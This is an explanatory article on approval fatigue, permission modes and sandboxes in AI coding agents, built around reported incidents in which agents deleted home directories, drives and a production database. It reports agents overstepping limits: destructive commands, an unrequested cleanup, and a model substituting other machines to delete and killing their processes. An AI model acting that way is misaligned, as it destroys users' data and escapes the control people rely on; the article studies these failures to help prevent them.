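# Approval fatigue and auto-approve modes in destructive AI agent incidents

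## How agents ask for permission, and what approval fatigue is

AI coding agents, such as Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, connect a language model to tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. They usually act on the user's computer with the user's privileges, so a wrong command can destroy data. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their file access, including a wiped drive and the loss of irreplaceable personal documents.

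Most of these products can therefore stop and ask the user before acting, and most also let the user turn off some or all of these questions. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many questions. It can make the questions useless, and it gives people a reason to turn them off.

### One task through the loop

An agent consists of a model and an agent harness, the program that carries out the model's actions and decides when to ask the user for permission. The model produces only text, so it cannot open or change a file itself. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something.

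Bolin (2026) traces a small job through this process in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The user types a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness puts the request into a longer input, which also includes the available tools, the current folder and instructions on when to seek permission, and sends it to the model. The model outputs a tool call to run a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the input and queries the model again. Now that the input contains the file's text, the model can call a tool to edit the file, and then perhaps another to run tests. The loop repeats until the model outputs an ordinary message reporting that the diagram is in place, which ends the turn and returns control to the user. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

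The harness can pause before running any tool call, and products differ on when it does. In Claude Code's Manual mode, according to Claude Code Docs' *Configure permissions*, reading the README would need no approval, because the file is inside the working folder. The edit and the test run would each bring up a permission prompt, a request that the user approve or refuse one action before the agent takes it. Zhong and colleagues compared the default settings of six harnesses and found that an edit to a project file raised a prompt in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot, but not in Codex, OpenCode or Cursor. For shell commands, most harnesses match the text of the command against a list of patterns. OpenCode shipped with 10 such patterns and Claude Code with about 150.

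In Claude Code, the permission prompt for a test run shows the title "Bash command", the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test` and a question about whether to proceed. The user can answer no; yes; yes, and don't ask again for this command; or, on some prompts, yes, and switch to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions. The last two answers also reduce the number of later prompts. "Don't ask again" saves a rule for all future sessions in that repository, but the matching answer for a file edit lasts only until the session ends. A plain no stops the turn. If the user adds a comment to the no, the harness passes it to the model as the reason, and work continues.

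The number of approval prompts a person sees depends on the task. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) write that asking Claude Code to refactor an authentication module can trigger dozens of prompts, though this is an illustration, not a measured count. Of the 21 production agent systems they examined, 15 ask for approval while the agent is running.

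### Permission modes

A permission mode is a setting that determines which actions an agent may take without asking. An auto-approve setting is any setting that lets actions run without asking a person, and these settings vary widely in what they allow. The examples below come from *Choose a permission mode* in the Claude Code Docs and from OpenAI's Codex documentation.

| Setting | Product example | What runs without asking the user | Who decides the rest |
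|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before most actions | Claude Code, Manual mode | File reads inside the working folders, and a few other actions such as starting a subagent | The user |
| Ask outside a trusted set | Codex, `untrusted` | Commands in the trusted set | The user |
| Accept file edits | Claude Code, `acceptEdits` | Reads, edits, and common file commands such as moving and copying | The user |
| Ask at the sandbox boundary | Codex, `on-request` | Work inside the sandbox | The user |
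| Classifier review | Claude Code, auto mode | Everything, subject to background checks | A second model |
| Bypass mode | Codex, full access | Everything, with no sandbox | Nobody |

Claude Code now normally starts in classifier review, a mode in which a second model allows or blocks each action in place of the user. Codex has a narrower version, Auto-review, in which a separate agent assesses requests to leave the sandbox. According to OpenAI, that agent considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. Actions that the sandbox already permits go ahead without this review.

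Bypass mode is the broadest auto-approve setting, which different products call skip-permissions, YOLO, Turbo or Full Access. Some checks can remain in this mode. Claude Code still prompts the user before removing certain critical folders, unless the user has disabled that prompt too, and it blocks any tool that the user has written a rule to forbid. Claude Code Docs recommend the mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines.

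Users can also grant permission for specific commands or tools through an allowlist, a saved list of those that run without a prompt. Answering "don't ask again" adds an entry to the list. An agent can also run without prompts and still be restricted. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode, meant for automated scripts, refuses nearly everything it would otherwise have asked about.

### Sandboxes

A permission prompt works only if a person pays attention to it. A sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a command can reach, works even if nobody reviews the command. OpenAI's Codex controls the two separately, with one setting for what the agent can technically do and another for when it must stop and ask. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, by default the operating system confines the agent's commands, typically to the current project, and network access is off.

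Suppose the test run from the README job contains a faulty cleanup step that deletes a folder elsewhere in the user's home directory. A permission prompt without a sandbox prevents the deletion only if the user refuses, because an approved command runs with all the user's privileges. A sandbox without a prompt lets the command start without anyone's consent but blocks the deletion, because the folder lies outside the sandbox's boundary. It would not protect the project's own files, which the agent must be able to change to do its work.

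In practice, sandboxes can also lead to permission prompts. They often block legitimate work, such as builds and test suites, and many harnesses then ask the user for permission to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated prompts of this kind push users to disable the sandbox entirely. Of the six harnesses they compared, only Codex and Cursor had a sandbox on by default. Three others left it to the user to turn on, and OpenCode had none. Bolin notes that even Codex's sandbox covers the built-in shell tool but not tools that the user connects from other servers.

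### What counts as approval fatigue

Approval fatigue occurs when a person pays less attention to the same kind of prompt after answering many of them. Much of it is probably habituation, the weakening of a response to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. A user who has approved forty harmless commands has learned to expect the next one to be harmless too.

People may also approve a prompt quickly out of deliberate trust rather than fatigue. A developer who wrote the test suite knows what `npm test` does and can correctly approve it without studying the prompt.

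People may also approve a request because they do not understand it. Someone may read every word of a command and still not know what it will do, and sometimes the prompt does not contain that information. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a build command in a project with a malicious dependency. The build can read the user's private keys and change settings outside the project, but the prompt shows only an ordinary build command.

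Turning off permission prompts in advance is also different from approval fatigue. A person who starts their first session in bypass mode has answered no prompts, so their attention to them has had no chance to decline. They may want speed, be running an overnight job, or be using a machine that holds nothing of value. They may also be weary of prompts from earlier sessions with another product, which makes this case the hardest to distinguish from fatigue.

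Fatigue, poor understanding of the commands, and deliberate trust predict different patterns of answers. If users are fatigued, their answers should get faster and less accurate as prompts accumulate. A user who doesn't understand the commands will make mistakes from the first prompt onward. A user acting on deliberate trust should still slow down at an unfamiliar command, even after many prompts. An approval rate alone, including the high rates Anthropic has reported for Claude Code, is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

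### Research on warnings before agents

Researchers were measuring how people respond to security prompts years before coding agents existed. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied the list of permissions that Android phones showed before each app installation. They surveyed 308 users online and interviewed 25 others, whom they watched installing apps. In both groups, 17% looked at the list. Of the 302 people who completed a three-question quiz on what the permissions meant, eight got everything right. Those who said they had looked at permissions during their last installation still averaged only 30.3% correct, compared with 18.6% for everyone else.

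In the interviews, ten people knew about the list but ignored it. Three of them volunteered that they used to look at it but had stopped, which fits the definition of fatigue. Another ten had never noticed the list, so fatigue can hardly explain why they didn't read it.

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied a much larger sample of warnings, more than 25 million, shown to real users of Chrome and Firefox. Their results went against the common view that nobody heeds such warnings. Users clicked through 7.2% of malware warnings in Firefox and 23.2% in Chrome. For SSL warnings, which appear when the browser cannot verify a site's identity, the rate was 33.0% in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

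Akhawe and Felt tried to explain why users clicked through Chrome's SSL warning so much more often than Firefox's. Firefox required three clicks and Chrome one, but they doubt that this mattered much, since 84% of people who made the first two clicks also made the third. Firefox's page had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title, which probably had some effect. Chrome also didn't let users click through on certain important sites. Its figures therefore left out cases where users would probably have heeded the warning, which could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap in click-through rates.

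Firefox also stored an exception by default once the user had made it, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. If a user turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times, Firefox records a click-through rate of 50% and Chrome records 90% for the same behaviour. Similarly, a "don't ask again" button in an agent removes easy approvals from all later counts, so approval rates from products with different buttons are not directly comparable.

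The browser data contain some signs of fatigue. In Chrome, the most common SSL error had the highest click-through rate, 81.8%, compared with 57.4% for expired certificates. People also clicked through it faster, about half of them within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. But Akhawe and Felt pooled data from all users, so their figures cannot show one person's attention falling. They also stress that clicking through may be an informed choice. About a fifth of the Firefox users who opened the dialog for adding an exception unticked the box that would have made it permanent, which people acting on pure reflex would not do.

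Later writing on agents sometimes overstates how often people ignored browser security warnings. Wang and colleagues state that users click through more than 90% of SSL warnings without reading them. Akhawe and Felt review laboratory studies of older browsers that found click-through rates of 90% or more, but the rates in their own field data were well below that. In one of those laboratory studies, more than 40% of participants said that being in a laboratory had influenced them to click through.

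A redesign can also change people's behavior without improving their understanding. Lemos (2015), in *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings*, reported on a later experiment in which graphics promoting the safe choice led many more users to follow it, though relatively few understood the text describing the threat.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured habituation in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). They first recorded participants' brain activity and eye movements as they viewed warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly overnight. In a three-week field experiment, 102 students then installed and ranked three apps each weekday from an app store the researchers had built. The instructions told them to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting photos or charging purchases to a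 credit card, and a quiz checked that they knew the four. At the start, the students rejected 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, those whose prompts always looked the same rejected 55%, and those whose prompts kept changing in colour, layout or animation rejected 76%.

Nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, so part of that drop may have come from students reasonably concluding that the store was safe. But the two groups had the same experience of the store and differed only in how their prompts looked, so the gap between their results is hard to explain unless attention was fading.

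Habituation can also spread from one message to another. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues had 600 online workers sort pictures of Batman and click away a routine notice about their score after each one. A security warning appeared either before the first notice or after fourteen of them. When the warning looked most like the notices, the odds of clicking through it were 2.6 times as high after fourteen notices as before any. The notices had no detectable effect on responses to the two warnings that looked clearly different. Some participants saw a yellow duck instead of a warning, and they dismissed it no faster late in the session than early on. Vance and colleagues conclude that people were not simply tired, so "fatigue" is a slightly misleading name for the effect.

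### What carries over to agents

The 2018 field experiment gives some reason to think that users will habituate to agent prompts even though every command is different. The permissions in that experiment also changed from one prompt to the next, and the students knew which four to look for, but they still missed more of them as the weeks went by. They saw fewer than five prompts a day on average, while a coding agent can produce that many in minutes. The Batman experiment suggests a further risk. Prompts within one product tend to share a layout, so users may respond to a rare dangerous command as they have learned to respond to routine ones.

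The percentages carry over much less well. Nearly all browser malware warnings are correct, so the ideal click-through rate is close to zero. An agent's request is a step in something the user asked for, and refusing it holds up the user's work. Most such requests are presumably fine, so the ideal approval rate is high, though nobody knows exactly how high. A 90% approval rate would be far too high for malware warnings but might be about right for agent commands, depending on which commands the user refuses.

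Developers may also find it easier than phone owners to judge what they see, since an agent's prompt shows one specific command, while the Android list described broad capabilities before the app had done anything. But expertise may not make people much more cautious. Akhawe and Felt found that Linux users and people running early test versions of the browsers, both presumably more technical groups, clicked through several kinds of warning more often than other users did.

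### Two routes from fatigue to damage

According to Zhong and colleagues, users who are prompted too often either approve everything blindly or turn on a bypass mode. In the first case, the prompts still work as designed. The harness displays the harmful command, the user answers yes, as they did to the forty prompts before it, and the command runs with their consent on record.

In the second case, the user turns off the prompts, and the harmful command comes later, perhaps in a different session, when the harness no longer asks for approval. This may happen gradually. Each "don't ask again" permanently removes one kind of prompt, and each offer to rerun a command outside the sandbox is a chance to abandon the sandbox altogether. An unread approval leaves investigators a record that the user approved a particular command, but a bypass mode leaves only a setting, which doesn't show whether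 the user chose it out of weariness, for speed, or because the job was going to run overnight.

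## Damage done while a person was approving or watching

In October 2025 Mike Wolak, a developer, reported in issue 10077 of Claude Code's public bug tracker that the tool had deleted every file he owned on his machine, although bypass mode was off. Docker has described the case in some detail, but it offers a sandbox for coding agents and so has an interest in such stories. An unsigned blog post, *Claude Code dangerously-skip-permissions*, adds a few facts.

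Wolak was working on a firmware project in a nested folder, on a copy of Ubuntu Linux running inside Windows. Claude Code ran `rm -rf`, which deletes folders and everything in them without asking for confirmation, starting from `/`, the root folder that contains everything else on the system. The log filled with thousands of "Permission denied" errors for system folders such as `/bin` and `/etc`. Linux stops ordinary users from deleting those folders, which can be reinstalled, but it lets them delete their own files, and Wolak lost all of his. Neither account mentions a recovery. Anthropic tagged the issue as a bug and a security matter.

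It is much less clear what Wolak saw before the command ran. Docker writes that the permission system failed to detect the danger before the user approved the command, which implies that he was prompted and said yes. But according to the blog post, the conversation log kept the command's output and not the command. Even with bypass mode off, a command can run because the user approved it, it matched an allowlist entry, or the harness wrongly classed it as harmless. The prompts didn't prevent the loss, but these accounts don't establish whether Wolak overlooked a warning or never got one.

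### A tilde in the wrong place

In a Unix shell, the program that interprets typed commands, `~` is shorthand for the user's home directory. That character is central to the next two reports.

On 28 November 2025 a developer with the username JeffreyUrban filed issue 12637. In an earlier session Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named `~`, and when it later tried to clean up, it deleted his home directory. Docker's retelling gives the command as `rm -rf ~`, while the blog post gives it as `rm -rf *`, run in the parent folder, where `*` matches everything. Docker's version is more plausible because shells replace tildes before they work out what `*` matches, so a `~` that comes from a `*` remains an ordinary file name. Neither account states the permission setting. The developer wrote that recovering from the loss was "super frustrating" and still going on.

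If Docker reported the command correctly, even someone who read an approval prompt might have accepted it. The agent was removing a stray folder called `~`, and `rm -rf ~` looks like the way to do that. Only a reader who remembered that the shell expands an unquoted tilde to the home directory would have refused.

Ten days later a Reddit user posted *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*. The user had asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository, and it ran this:

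`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The shell handles that line in four steps:

1. It splits the line at the spaces, which gives the command `rm`, the option `-rf` and four separate targets.
2. It finds that the last target begins with an unquoted tilde and replaces `~/` with the path of the home directory, such as `/Users/name/`.
3. It starts `rm` with the resulting list. `rm` never receives the tilde, only an ordinary path like the other three.
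4. `rm` deletes each target and everything inside it, without asking.

The shell expanded the tilde to the home directory because the space before it made it the start of a word. If the command had contained `plan/~/` instead, `rm` would have looked for a folder named `~` inside `plan`, and `-f` would have suppressed the error if there was none.

The user lost the Desktop and Documents folders, the Keychain that holds a Mac's saved passwords, application data and Claude Code's own credentials. Docker states that recovery was impossible because the Mac's drive clears deleted blocks, but in the original post the user only asked whether the damage was reversible. No one knows why the model added the last target. The next day, Willison (2025) quoted a statement that the agent "accidentally included" it, but Claude produced that statement when the user showed it the log, and it gives no reason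 for the mistake.

The post did not state the permission setting. In a Hacker News discussion, several people assumed that the user had switched off the prompts. One argued that Claude Code never runs `rm` without approval, so the user must be at fault either way. A few doubted that the deletion had happened. Another commenter then found a reply by the user in the Reddit thread saying this was the "first time I've had any issues with yolo mode", which almost certainly means bypass mode. The command probably never appeared in an approval prompt, even though it is the most widely shared example of a command that people miss in one.

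It still shows how carefully a person has to read an approval prompt. The command is 31 characters long, and the last two cause nearly all the damage. A person who asked for a clean-up would expect to see the first three targets, and all four end in a slash. The developer Walker remarked that the first half of the line looks fine, and that anyone who had already approved `rm` in general would have had no chance to catch the rest. Frequent requests make careful reading harder. One LessWrong commenter, cited in the unsigned blog post, estimated roughly 100 requests an hour, or one every 36 seconds, though the rate varies a great deal with the task.

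Anthropic says Claude Code's prompt before deleting critical folders now covers an `rm` aimed at the home directory, even in a sandbox mode that otherwise runs commands automatically. The user still has to notice why this command needed approval when others did not.

Cursor users have reported similar losses. In *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session*, a user described asking for help with a web demo on a Mac and losing personal files when Cursor ran `rm -rf ~ && ls -la`. macOS blocked some of the deletions. The user wrote that the command ran "without warning or confirmation", which suggests an auto-approve setting or an allowlist entry, but the bug description mentions neither. An approval prompt would have had a good chance of preventing the loss, since fixing a web demo doesn't require deleting the home directory.

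### DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* describes how, on the night of 26 February 2026, Claude Code destroyed the course platform of DataTalks.Club, the teaching community he runs. Grigorev was watching the run and read the name of the destructive command before it finished.

Grigorev used Terraform to manage his servers on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Terraform builds infrastructure from a written description and records what it has built in a state file. `terraform plan` lists the changes it would make, `terraform apply` makes them, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything recorded in the state file. When Grigorev wanted to add a second website, Claude recommended a separate Terraform project, but he put the site in the existing one to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

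Grigorev was also using a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one. Without that file, Terraform treated his existing infrastructure as absent and began creating it again. He noticed a long list of new resources, asked why there were so many, and stopped the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

Grigorev's article does not give Claude Code's permission mode, but in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said he had been running it with permissions skipped. The Terraform plan listed about a hundred resources when he expected five or six, and Claude Code was already applying it while he was still taking that in. So the incident happened in bypass mode while Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, was paying attention.

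Grigorev then told Claude Code to find the duplicates and delete only those. In the interview, he recalled also telling it not to touch production and to show him the list first. Meanwhile, he fetched an archive of the old Terraform folder, including its state file, and pointed Claude Code to it to compare the two sets of resources. Claude Code unpacked the archive into the working folder, which replaced the new state file with the old one. Grigorev didn't notice. The state file now listed the whole production system.

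The agent then said it would run `terraform destroy` because that would be cleaner than deleting resources one by one. This seemed logical to Grigorev, since Terraform had created the duplicates, and he let the agent run the command. Then the course site stopped loading. The command had deleted the database, the network and the servers, along with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. AWS had deleted the automatic backups together with the database.

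Grigorev paid for a higher support tier, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS staff found a snapshot he could not see from his own account. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows of students' answers.

Fortune (2026) attributed the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates but not the deletion. If the laptop's own state file had still been in place, `terraform destroy` would have removed only the newly created resources. Swapping the state files made the command dangerous, and the command's name gives no sign of that.

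A Claude Code prompt at the last step probably would not have saved the database, because it would have shown Grigorev `terraform destroy`, which he had already read and agreed with. An earlier prompt to approve unpacking the archive might have helped more, but only if he had realized how the new state file would affect a later command.

Terraform's own prompt is better because it normally lists every resource it is about to delete and waits for the user to type "yes" before destroying anything. In his timeline, Grigorev calls the destructive step an "auto-approve command", which is Terraform's term for skipping that prompt. The list would have included the production database, and he might well have noticed, since he had caught the oddly long list an hour earlier.

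Afterwards he stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. Claude Code can no longer execute commands or write files in that work; it helps generate a plan, which he reviews and runs himself. He moved the state file into shared cloud storage and turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. He also set up backups outside Terraform's control and a nightly job that restores the latest backup and checks that the copy answers a query. By the time of the interview he had moved the new site to its own Terraform project, but he kept a single AWS account because a second seemed excessive for one person.

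Grigorev blames himself, not Claude, and the first lesson he drew was that he had delegated too much. But deletion protection and independent backups would help even if he again misread what an agent was about to do.

### Commands that do not show what they will delete

The tilde command and `terraform destroy` call for different remedies. Someone who read the tilde command slowly and knew what a tilde does could have refused it from its text alone. Even a careful reader couldn't have seen the danger in the text of `terraform destroy`, because its effect depended on a file that the agent had replaced a few minutes earlier. Less fatigue would help with the tilde command but would do little for Grigorev, who was aware of the risk and had already stopped the agent once that evening.

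A Cursor user described an even plainer example in *Agent ran destructive delete script on dev vault without warning*. The user had asked the agent to rename two repositories and package one as a zip file for release. The agent wrote a packaging script and ran it with a command that named the script, a source folder, the zip option and a version number, but no output folder. The script defaulted to the folder where the user kept daily notes and projects, and emptied it before copying anything in. The user lost the whole folder, including its Git history.

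The user wrote that the agent had acted without "explicit consent", which leaves the permission setting unclear. In an approval prompt, the command would have looked like a routine packaging job. The deletion line was in the script, so the user could have caught it if prompted to approve creating that file, but only by reading the code and working out where the default path led.

Sometimes the information a person needs to judge a command is in an earlier step. *Prevent Claude Code rm -rf Disasters* includes a report from April 2026 in which Claude moved files into a subfolder and then deleted the parent folder, destroying about 1,500 files (50 GB). Each command could pass for ordinary tidying, and a person approving them one at a time would have had to remember the first while judging the second. The entry does not give the permission setting. yurukusa, who wrote the list, makes safety tools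 for Claude Code.

The largest loss of this kind came in September 2026. According to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the developer had asked the agent to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. Most of the jobs went well, but one involved rebuilding a test environment that contained Windows junctions.

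A junction looks like a folder but points to another folder. A program that deletes a folder's contents can remove only the junction, or it can follow the junction and delete the files in the other folder. The agent's deletion followed the junction and deleted the live working files. It also damaged the project's Git database so badly that the file history could not be recovered. Reddit users criticised the developer for having no remote backup.

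SC Media UK's account does not include the permission setting, and the developer has since deleted the original post, so the story rests on one person's description. The setting may have mattered less than usual, because a command to clear a test environment names that environment, not the folders its junctions lead to. A developer who didn't already know where the junctions led, and didn't stop to list them, could reasonably have approved it. Watching would not have helped much either, because the files were disappearing at about 470 a second. An earlier report on yurukusa's list describes `rm -rf` following junctions and deleting the entire `C:\Users` folder, where Windows keeps every user's documents.

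The agent's permission setting is unclear in two cases. In *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a user reported in mid-2026 that the agent had tried to remove one add-on folder for an image-generation program. Faulty quotation marks made the deletion start from the top of the `D:` drive. The user lost the program, some games and other files, and the command skipped the Recycle Bin. The CyberSec Guru, a security blog, describes a similar quoting error that Claude Code made while clearing a cache for a Bengaluru project that digitally preserves historical inscriptions. The command deleted the project's files.

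A quoting error is visible on the screen, but spotting it requires working out how the shell will split the line, which many competent developers could not do reliably at a glance. The Cursor user advised others to review an agent's shell commands before approving them, which is sensible but would help only people who can parse those commands.

A careful person can open the script, list the junctions or check the state file before answering a prompt. But that turns a one-second decision into several minutes of work, and few people will do it for dozens of prompts in a session. A later section covers how many reported incidents had prompts this uninformative, and another covers systems that show a command's effects before it runs.

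Models miss the same hazards. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents offline, each with a matched control that lacked only the hazard blamed for the damage. Agents built on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, and in at most 1% of the controls. Of the 72 incidents that had harmed someone outside a test, 62 involved no attacker. In those 62, the agent was doing its assigned task and overlooked something ordinary, such as a test suite connected to the live database.

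They then added a warning after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence. Harm fell for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they replaced the warning with a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, harm stayed between 83% and 98%. The specific information reduced harm, not the interruption. They didn't test whether people respond in the same way, but an ordinary permission prompt is more like the note than the warning, because it interrupts the user and shows the command but usually doesn't mention the hazard.

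The same researchers found that the models caused no harm when the user had to confirm actions. Outside an experiment, confirmation prevents harm only if the user refuses the harmful action, and Grigorev would probably have approved `terraform destroy` if asked.

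## Damage done while prompts were off

Turning prompts off makes a loss more likely only if the user would have refused the harmful command, and Grigorev probably would have approved it. In other incidents, the user learned that the command had run by discovering the damage. In those cases, how much the setting mattered depends on what a prompt would have shown and who would have read it.

### Antigravity and the D: drive

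Google announced Antigravity, an agent-based coding tool, on 18 November 2025. The AI Incident Database's *Antigravity IDE* page dates the loss of a user's entire D: drive to 27 November.

The user was a photographer and graphic designer from Greece who asked reporters to call him Tassos M. According to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025), he is not a developer and knows only a bit of HTML, CSS and JavaScript. He was building a program that would let him rate photographs and sort them into folders by rating. According to Windows Central, he needed to delete the cache of the program's server before restarting it, and he asked the agent to do this.

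The agent ran `rmdir /s /q`, a Windows command that deletes a folder and its contents without a confirmation prompt, on the top folder of the drive. The command bypassed the Recycle Bin, and Tassos could not recover the files. Zhong and colleagues attribute the choice of the wrong folder to mishandled quotation marks, the same kind of error that later erased the contents of a Cursor user's D: drive.

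There is good evidence that prompts were off. The Register and PiunikaWeb (2025) both report that Tassos was using Turbo mode, Antigravity's bypass mode for terminal commands, and he named the mode in the title of the video he posted as proof. The Register does not give his reason for choosing it. Zhong and colleagues, however, note in their list of incidents that something called "SafeToAutoRun" bypassed approval. The name suggests that the model or the harness had classed the command as harmless. If so, a narrower setting that relied on the same classification might also have let it through.

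If the quotation marks were at fault, a prompt would probably have shown Tassos a delete command containing the path of the cache folder, just after he had asked the agent to delete the cache. As a photographer who knows a little JavaScript, he would very likely have approved it. The model's error was enough to destroy the drive, and Turbo mode removed a check that he was poorly equipped to use.

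A sandbox that limited the agent to the project folder would have protected everything else on the drive, whether or not he understood the command. A backup on another drive held most of what he lost, but a backup is useful only if the agent can't reach it. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) cites a report of a coding agent that destroyed a production volume and all its backups in nine seconds.

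### GPT-5.6 Sol and Matt Shumer's home directory

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that the strongest version, Sol, came with a new "ultra" mode that makes it work harder and delegate parts of a task. On 10 July, Matt Shumer, an investor and head of the AI company OthersideAI, wrote that Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac.

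Shumer was running a cleanup task in Codex with Ultra switched on. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a subagent that the main agent had assigned a review expanded `$HOME` wrongly and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox` on his home directory. He stopped the command after it had deleted a great deal.

Full Access was the setting that let the command run, and Shumer acknowledged using it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. Ultra affects how much work the model does and how many agents share it, not its permissions, and someone could use it with every approval prompt on. Ultra may still have mattered, because a person has more to follow when more agents work at once.

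Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained the deletions in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced on 16 July. OpenAI had looked into "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened when Full Access was on and the model ran without a sandbox or Auto-review. The model would try to override `$HOME` to create a temporary folder, then delete `$HOME` instead, which Sottiaux called an "honest mistake".

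`$HOME` is an environment variable, a named value that the shell passes to the programs it starts. It normally holds the path of the user's home directory, where many programs store settings and caches. Pointing it at a temporary folder for one test is a sensible way to keep the test's leftovers out of the user's files. Afterwards the temporary folder has to go. The danger is that an override can apply to a single command and then lapse:

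1. The agent runs a test with `HOME` set to a temporary folder for that command only.
2. The command ends, and `$HOME` again means the user's real home directory.
3. The agent tells the shell to delete `$HOME`, intending the temporary folder.
4. The shell replaces `$HOME` with the real path, and `rm -rf` deletes what is there.

Sottiaux did not spell out these steps, and the slip may have taken another form on Shumer's machine.

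A prompt could have looked different depending on whether `$HOME` was expanded before or after it appeared. If it had shown `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`, almost any Mac user who read it would have refused, because the path is the user's whole home folder. That is much easier to catch than the stray tilde in the December 2025 case. But if the prompt had shown `rm -rf "$HOME"` straight after a command that set `HOME` to a temporary folder, even a good programmer could have mistaken it for correct cleanup. The reported command has the first form, so Full Access probably removed a useful check here, provided Shumer would have read a prompt raised by a subagent in the middle of a long job.

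If Codex's default sandbox had been on, Shumer might still have lost the project in either case, but he would have kept most of his other files.

### Other losses with the same model

Joey Kudish, a developer, lost files in a similar way. By his account, Sol finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup he had never asked for.

The first agent then passed an incorrect or incomplete path to a subagent, which started deleting files from Kudish's home directory. He recovered the files from backups. The cleanup was overreach, and the target was also wrong. Kudish was not expecting any deletion, so a prompt would have given him two reasons to refuse.

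Bruno Lemos, a Brazilian developer, lost a production database. In a screenshot that eWeek describes, the model wrote that it had "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which cleared the tables. According to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, he too was using Full Access. OpenAI's account of `$HOME` does not explain this loss. A prompt would probably have shown an ordinary test command, which most developers approve without much thought. Either Codex's default block on network access or a development environment without production credentials would have stopped the tests from reaching a database on another machine.

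Vaughan (2026) writes in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that every reported deletion happened in Full Access mode with no sandbox. OpenAI said only that this was the most common situation. Even if Vaughan is right, we can't tell how often Full Access leads to a loss, because nobody has published the number of sessions that ran in that mode. Sottiaux said deletions happen "extremely rarely" but gave no rate (quoted in Slashdot: *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*).

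Losses in Full Access also predate GPT-5.6. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a user in Australia reported that the app emptied the project and deleted files from the Desktop and several other folders on 7 March, while running GPT-5.4 in Full Access. Zhong and colleagues list a report from the same forum of more than 370 GB lost outside the project, with at least eight other users describing the same behaviour.

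### What OpenAI had measured before the release

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated the day before Shumer's loss, has a section called "Avoiding Accidental Data-Destructive Actions". OpenAI gives the model a task in a workspace where testers have planted the user's changes and data, and measures whether the model finishes without overwriting them. This test is narrower than the section's title suggests and doesn't cover cases like Shumer's.

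| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and did the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Sol did slightly worse than its predecessor at leaving the user's changes alone and equally well on the combined measure. OpenAI had evaluated and deployed earlier models with extra instructions to be careful, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting without those instructions, so the comparison may partly reflect their absence. The planted conflicts make the tasks deliberately hard, so a score of 0.83 does not mean that Sol destroys data in 17% of ordinary jobs. The test also does not measure whether a model will mistake a home directory for a temporary folder.

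The system card also describes a test that bears more directly on the July deletions. OpenAI took the beginnings of real coding sessions by its own staff, had GPT-5.5 and Sol each continue them in a simulated environment, and used an automated monitor to grade the results. Sol took severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI defines these as actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI says the absolute rates were low and that it saw a similar increase in real internal use.

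In one internal session, a user authorized the deletion of three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others, killed the processes running there and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine might be lost. OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to the model's tendency to treat an action as allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it. An approval prompt could have helped here, because it would have shown machine names that the user had not given.

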